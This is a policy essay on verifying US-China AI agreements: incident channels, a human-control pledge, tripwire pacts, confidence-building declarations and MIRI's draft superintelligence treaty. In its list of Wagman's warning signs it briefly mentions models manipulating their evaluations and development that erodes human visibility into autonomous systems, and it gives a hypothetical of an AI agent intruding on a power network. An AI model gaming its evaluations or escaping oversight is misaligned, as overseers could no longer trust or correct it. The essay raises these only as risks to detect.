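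Bessent said that competition over AI would not affect the understanding. That is plausible for the decision to start a war, which no leader wants to leave to software, but much less plausible once a war has begun. Lonergan lists autonomous manoeuvre and finding targets among the military advantages that AI offers. A side whose drones must wait for permission to attack may lose them to an enemy whose drones don't have to wait. Each commander would also have good reason to suspect that the enemy had already dropped the rule.

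Cheating is also hard to define when nobody has said what human involvement means, because even an officer who approves a list of 500 targets in one minute is involved. Investigators who recovered a drone and examined its software could not easily show whether someone had approved its last attack. A written text could at least specify which weapons the rule covers and how much time and information the human must have. That would give other governments a standard to cite, even if they could seldom prove a breach.

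### Sharing warnings

The two governments did publish matching texts on a more modest idea, a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Before the September 2026 summit, Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York, and American officials proposed a way for each country to notify the other of AI incidents that affected national security. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. But the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. China's State Council issued almost the same wording the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which differ mainly in their name for the technology,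 since the Trump administration calls AI "super intelligence".

The channel was still under development on 12 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). Two days earlier, Bessent had said in a speech that it would carry rapid warnings of serious incidents. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reports that the dialogue would also cover how to assess advanced models before deployment.

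Lonergan judges the channel and the dialogue as confidence-building measures, which might reduce the risk that an accident leads to a war. She writes that neither is arms control or comes with verification or enforcement. They would not slow either country's AI work or change the balance of power between them.

The lack of inspectors matters much less for a promise to report AI incidents to other governments, because a state can break it only by staying silent or sending false information. States would often have a reason to report. If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese power company's network by mistake, Washington would want Beijing to know quickly that nobody had ordered an attack. If Washington said nothing, the Chinese engineers would probably notice the intrusion anyway. They would have lost time, but would be no worse off than if the reporting channel had never existed.

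Governments would have a stronger motive to hide incidents that revealed a secret project or a weakness the other side could exploit. These are also the incidents a rival would have most trouble discovering by itself. False reports could also do harm, by misleading investigators or concealing a real attack. The two governments could reduce that risk by requiring each warning to include technical details that the recipient can test, such as the addresses an AI agent is using or a sample of its code.

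### Capping or pausing development

A promise to stop building more powerful AI is the hardest to keep without checks, because each side is tempted to cheat and fears that the other will. Shlomit Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that if American laboratories slow down while China continues at full speed, Washington could lose its advantage in what may become the most consequential technology of the century. Wagman adds that if Beijing restrains its own developers but believes American laboratories are secretly advancing, it has a strong reason to defect.

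Nearly every country with a strong AI industry could gain by cheating. Because a finished model is easy to copy, governments could not rely on punishing a violation afterwards. They would need to detect the work while it was under way, which an agreement without verification cannot ensure.

Wagman, a fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School who used to run Israel's authority against money laundering, proposes a pact for governments that do not trust each other. She would not have them negotiate how fast AI should develop. They would agree in advance on warning signs, and on particular steps that developers must slow or pause when those signs appear. Her examples include:

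- a rapid rise in how much AI research AI does by itself;
- more sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their evaluations;
- a sharp advance towards dangerous biological or cyber abilities;
- an unusual increase in the use of chips;
- development methods that leave humans much less able to see what autonomous systems are doing.

She accepts that perfect verification is impossible. Her aim is to make cheating "sufficiently detectable, and sufficiently costly" that complying becomes the rational choice.

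The proposal has two advantages over a permanent cap. Governments would find it easier to sign because they give up nothing until the warning signs appear. They would also settle what counts as danger before a crisis, while neither side knows which of them the rule will hurt.

But those features also make the pact weaker when it matters. A country whose AI has started to do most of its own research may be close to a decisive lead, so it would have the most to gain from breaking the pact just when it was required to stop. Of Wagman's warning signs, other countries could hope to observe only the growth in chip use from outside. The laboratory or its government would have to report the rest, so the pact would need a great deal of reliable information even if it may not need trust. Wagman suggests that independent evaluators working inside AI companies could supply part of the technical machinery,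 but says they would not solve the problem between rival states.

### What an AI declaration would have to contain

Participants in a workshop organised by OpenAI and the University of California, Berkeley, made an early proposal for AI confidence-building measures, published in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023). They recommended crisis hotlines, joint exercises in which teams test models or rehearse a crisis, and sharing incidents, datasets and evaluations. They also recommended that developers label AI-generated content and publish *system cards*, which are reports on a model's abilities, risks and safeguards.

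They argued that voluntary measures suit a fast-moving technology because governments can easily revise or discard them. Governments may also accept such measures before they are willing to stake their reputation on a treaty, and a small measure can later become a formal rule. The BWC's history supports the claim about acceptance better than the claim about formal rules, since its yearly declarations have grown in number without becoming a system for judging compliance.

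The participants also insisted that companies take part. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) go further in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, writing that the leading AI laboratories can alter global security faster than states and international organisations can design regulations, and that decisions about releasing a model can directly affect the risk from weapons of mass destruction. A declaration limited to government laboratories would leave out most of the important work.

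BWC declarations reassure readers mainly about countries they already trust. An AI declaration would be more useful if it covered facts that are hard to falsify consistently. For example, it could list every large data centre, with the number and origin of its chips. If a government left out 50,000 chips, comparing its list with chip makers' sales records could reveal the omission.

| Weakness of the BWC's declarations | What an AI declaration would need |
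| --- | --- |
| Readers cannot easily check the contents | Chip numbers, suppliers and power use for each large site |
| The support unit may not analyse them | A small staff free to compare them with sales records, satellite images and other public sources |
| Readers have no agreed way to ask about a gap | A named official in each country and a deadline for replies |
| Governments file once a year on dated forms | Notice of each very large training run before it starts, and forms that experts can revise without unanimous consent |
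| Most are closed to the public | A public version of every declaration, with a restricted annex for sensitive details |
| Silence carries no penalty | Loss of a shared benefit, such as other members' safety tests, for a state that does not file |

A useful declaration would also describe what each large training run produced. It could include the results of tests for dangerous abilities, the safeguards the developer had added, and any serious incident since the last report. Tencent's report on Hy4 suggests that companies can publish some of this and hire outsiders to examine the rest. Governments would also have to declare their military data centres, even if they said nothing about the work inside. Otherwise, these exempt sites would be the obvious place to cheat.

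Shoker and colleagues thought developers could cooperate on safety without giving away what makes their models powerful, because safety research and performance research are separate pursuits. The separation is less clear for test results. If a developer reports that a new model can break into well-defended networks, it warns others of a safety risk but also shows a rival how good the model is at espionage. Governments would probably share testing methods long before they shared scores.

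### An agreement that assumes distrust

The most detailed alternative to these voluntary steps is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that considers advanced AI a threat to human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) aims to delay *superintelligence*, defined as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The treaty centres on verification because the parties would not trust one another.

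Their draft prohibits any training run above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and anything smaller would be unrestricted. These limits are severe enough to rule out DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, which took about four times the maximum. A coalition led by the United States and China would locate existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory and check how their owners used them. It would also restrict research that led towards superintelligence or made the agreement harder to verify. The coalition would aim to include every country, because a deal between the two countries alone would only hold until developers elsewhere caught up, which Scher and colleagues think might take a couple of years.

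In a later post, MIRI responded to the objection that China would sign and then cheat. Its answer includes chip counts, checks on power use, inspections and whistleblowers. It also suggests permanently stationing auditors at companies that used to do AI research, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does with two inspectors at each nuclear power plant. Developers who trained a model with more than 10²² operations would have to show inspectors their code, and any technique missing from an approved list would count as a sign of forbidden research.

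MIRI admits that some chips would escape. The post's guess is that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would stay hidden, and that the number would fall as chips wore out. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in a number format commonly used for training, so even 10,000 of them running at 40% efficiency would reach the treaty's limit in about three days. The hidden chips could therefore produce an illegal model without matching the computing power of the largest legal data centre.

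The plan for research is less developed. MIRI says it does not yet have a precise definition of the research it would restrict. It cites early evidence that developers tested about two-thirds of recent innovations with fewer than 10²² operations, below the level at which inspectors would look. The plan relies partly on the small number of important researchers. MIRI guesses that if the top 500 stopped, progress in algorithms would fall to perhaps a third of its current rate. That advantage would disappear if AI systems took over the research, which is one reason MIRI wants an agreement soon.

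MIRI's confidence depends most on its expectation that leaders who believed superintelligence could kill everyone would accept intrusive inspection, spend billions on improving it, and threaten to destroy the AI infrastructure of a country that refused. MIRI acknowledges that the political will for this does not exist today.

A leader who was sure that superintelligence would be fatal would be more willing to admit inspectors and would also have no wish to build it in secret, so states would have little reason to break the ban. Verification would still matter because no leader could be certain that the others were equally convinced. The hardest case is a rival who thinks the danger is real but believes its own scientists could manage it. Threats might deter a small country from taking that chance. But if the United States or China bombed the other's data centres, it could start a nuclear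 war, so each might doubt that the other would carry out such a threat.

Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that their agreement would mean giving up useful AI abilities and America's technological lead, risking leaks of secrets to inspectors, and imposing costs on industry. Governments accepted the BWC partly because it avoided such drawbacks.

### Should governments begin with an unverified text?

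Supporters of beginning without verification can point to the benefits of the talks themselves. Former American officials quoted in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) say that AI safety discussions give the United States valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. China presumably learns something about the United States too, so the talks could reduce fear on both sides. Kelly and colleagues say in their article's title that the two countries "need a habit of talking" before the first AI crisis. Officials who have met several times will find it easier to judge whether a strange report over the incident channel is honest.

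Talks can also continue when leaders would not sign anything stronger. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the two governments held the first session of their new dialogue in September 2026, while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails for AI. Two months later, he was speaking of joint guardrails.

A written promise may also strengthen a norm. Lonergan notes that the Chinese statement of September 2026 echoed the nuclear statement of 2024, and the understanding in Shenzhen then extended the idea to other military action. None of this proves that either army changed its behaviour, but an official who opposes a reckless programme can cite a public promise, as South African civilians could cite the BWC in the early 1990s. Scher and colleagues also expect that waiting would make an agreement harder to verify, as chips and skills spread.

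Opponents can answer that a weak treaty may be very hard to strengthen. The BWC had no provision for inspections when governments signed it, and when most of them wanted to add some in 2001, one large state could stop them. By then companies and military laboratories had grown used to working without inspections. An AI treaty might become hard to strengthen sooner, since each new data centre built without monitoring equipment would add to the cost of installing it later. Leaders could also use the existing treaty as a reason to do nothing more.

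Another objection, shared by Dodge and Hochberg, is that an unverified agreement restrains only honest states. James Lewis told CEPA that none of China's past commitments had "particularly come to fruition". His colleague Elly Rostoum recalled a mid-2010s agreement in which the United States and China promised to stop hacking each other, and said that whatever force it once had was "pretty much gone". Hacking is useful, cheap and easy to deny, so this precedent is more discouraging for a cap on AI development than for an incident channel. Chinese officials could make a similar complaint about the United States, whose intelligence agencies also have a long record of secrecy.

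Thorbecke doubts a treaty is the place to start. She thinks appealing to each side's self-interest may achieve more than any accord between leaders, and that companies and researchers could share safety findings without a treaty.

The two sides are partly talking about different commitments. A state that keeps AI out of nuclear launch decisions loses almost nothing if its rival secretly does otherwise, since delegating the decision would make both less safe and give the rival little advantage. Starting without verification is a reasonable risk for that commitment, and for warnings and incident reports. But a state that obeys a cap while its rival breaks it could lose its whole strategic position. For caps, the objection that an unverified treaty puts honest states at a disadvantage is strong enough that governments would do better to negotiate monitoring first, or at least delay the limits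 until monitoring works.

The danger of being stuck with a weak text is more general, but drafters can reduce it. They could give the agreement an expiry date, so that it would lapse unless the parties renewed it. They could also let a large majority of the parties, rather than all of them, revise the technical rules. Neither measure would have forced the United States to accept the protocol in 2001, but an expiry date would have made every government decide whether an unimproved BWC was worth renewing, at the risk of losing the treaty.

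### Hedges against cheating

Governments that accept a promise they cannot fully check can prepare for someone to break it. Whistleblowers are likely to be the best source on small or secret projects. AI researchers already speak out in public. Wagman mentions Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning about the race towards self-improving AI. A law that protects whistleblowers from dismissal and lawsuits would help expose a company that was deceiving its own government.

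Whistleblower protection would do little when the government ordered the cheating, because an engineer who told a foreign state could go to prison for espionage. An agreement could require every party to let its citizens report violations to a joint body, but the governments most likely to cheat would be the least likely to honour that clause. Whistleblower protection may therefore expose American violations more often than Chinese ones. The United States would be safer if it used such protection to police its own companies and did not rely on it to detect violations abroad.

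National intelligence agencies can monitor compliance without the other side's permission. In their 1972 missile agreements, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or deliberately hide what the satellites were used to monitor. An AI agreement could likewise forbid governments to disguise large data centres or bury them to conceal their heat. The draft by Scher and colleagues goes further by letting the United States and China gather their own evidence, so that neither depends on an international body's findings. But a government often cannot show its evidence without losing the source. Other countries then have to decide whether to believe an accusation without seeing the evidence, as they do with American reports on Russia's biological work.

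MIRI discusses, without endorsing, a more unusual precaution. An international authority could run a closely supervised project with about as many chips as it thought a cheat might have hidden, to learn how far a secret effort could have got. This would reduce guesswork in the estimates, but it would involve some of the research that the treaty existed to prevent.

An exit clause can make an agreement safer for a nervous state, because a government that suspects cheating and can leave lawfully has less reason to start a secret programme as a precaution. The BWC allows a party to leave on three months' notice. For AI, the right notice period depends on which danger worries the drafters more. Short notice lets a frightened government resume work before a cheating rival gets too far ahead, but it also helps a government that plans to prepare quietly, leave and then race ahead.

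In Gan's model, a country that resumed development two years into a pause would need a little under six months to reach the point where its rival had stopped. With three months' notice, the rival would have almost nine months to react, if the departing state kept its promise until the notice ran out. Drafters could also let a state with evidence of cheating suspend its own limits at once while the parties examine the case. They would have to decide how much evidence is enough, and without agreed verification the state that wants to suspend would probably make that judgement alone.
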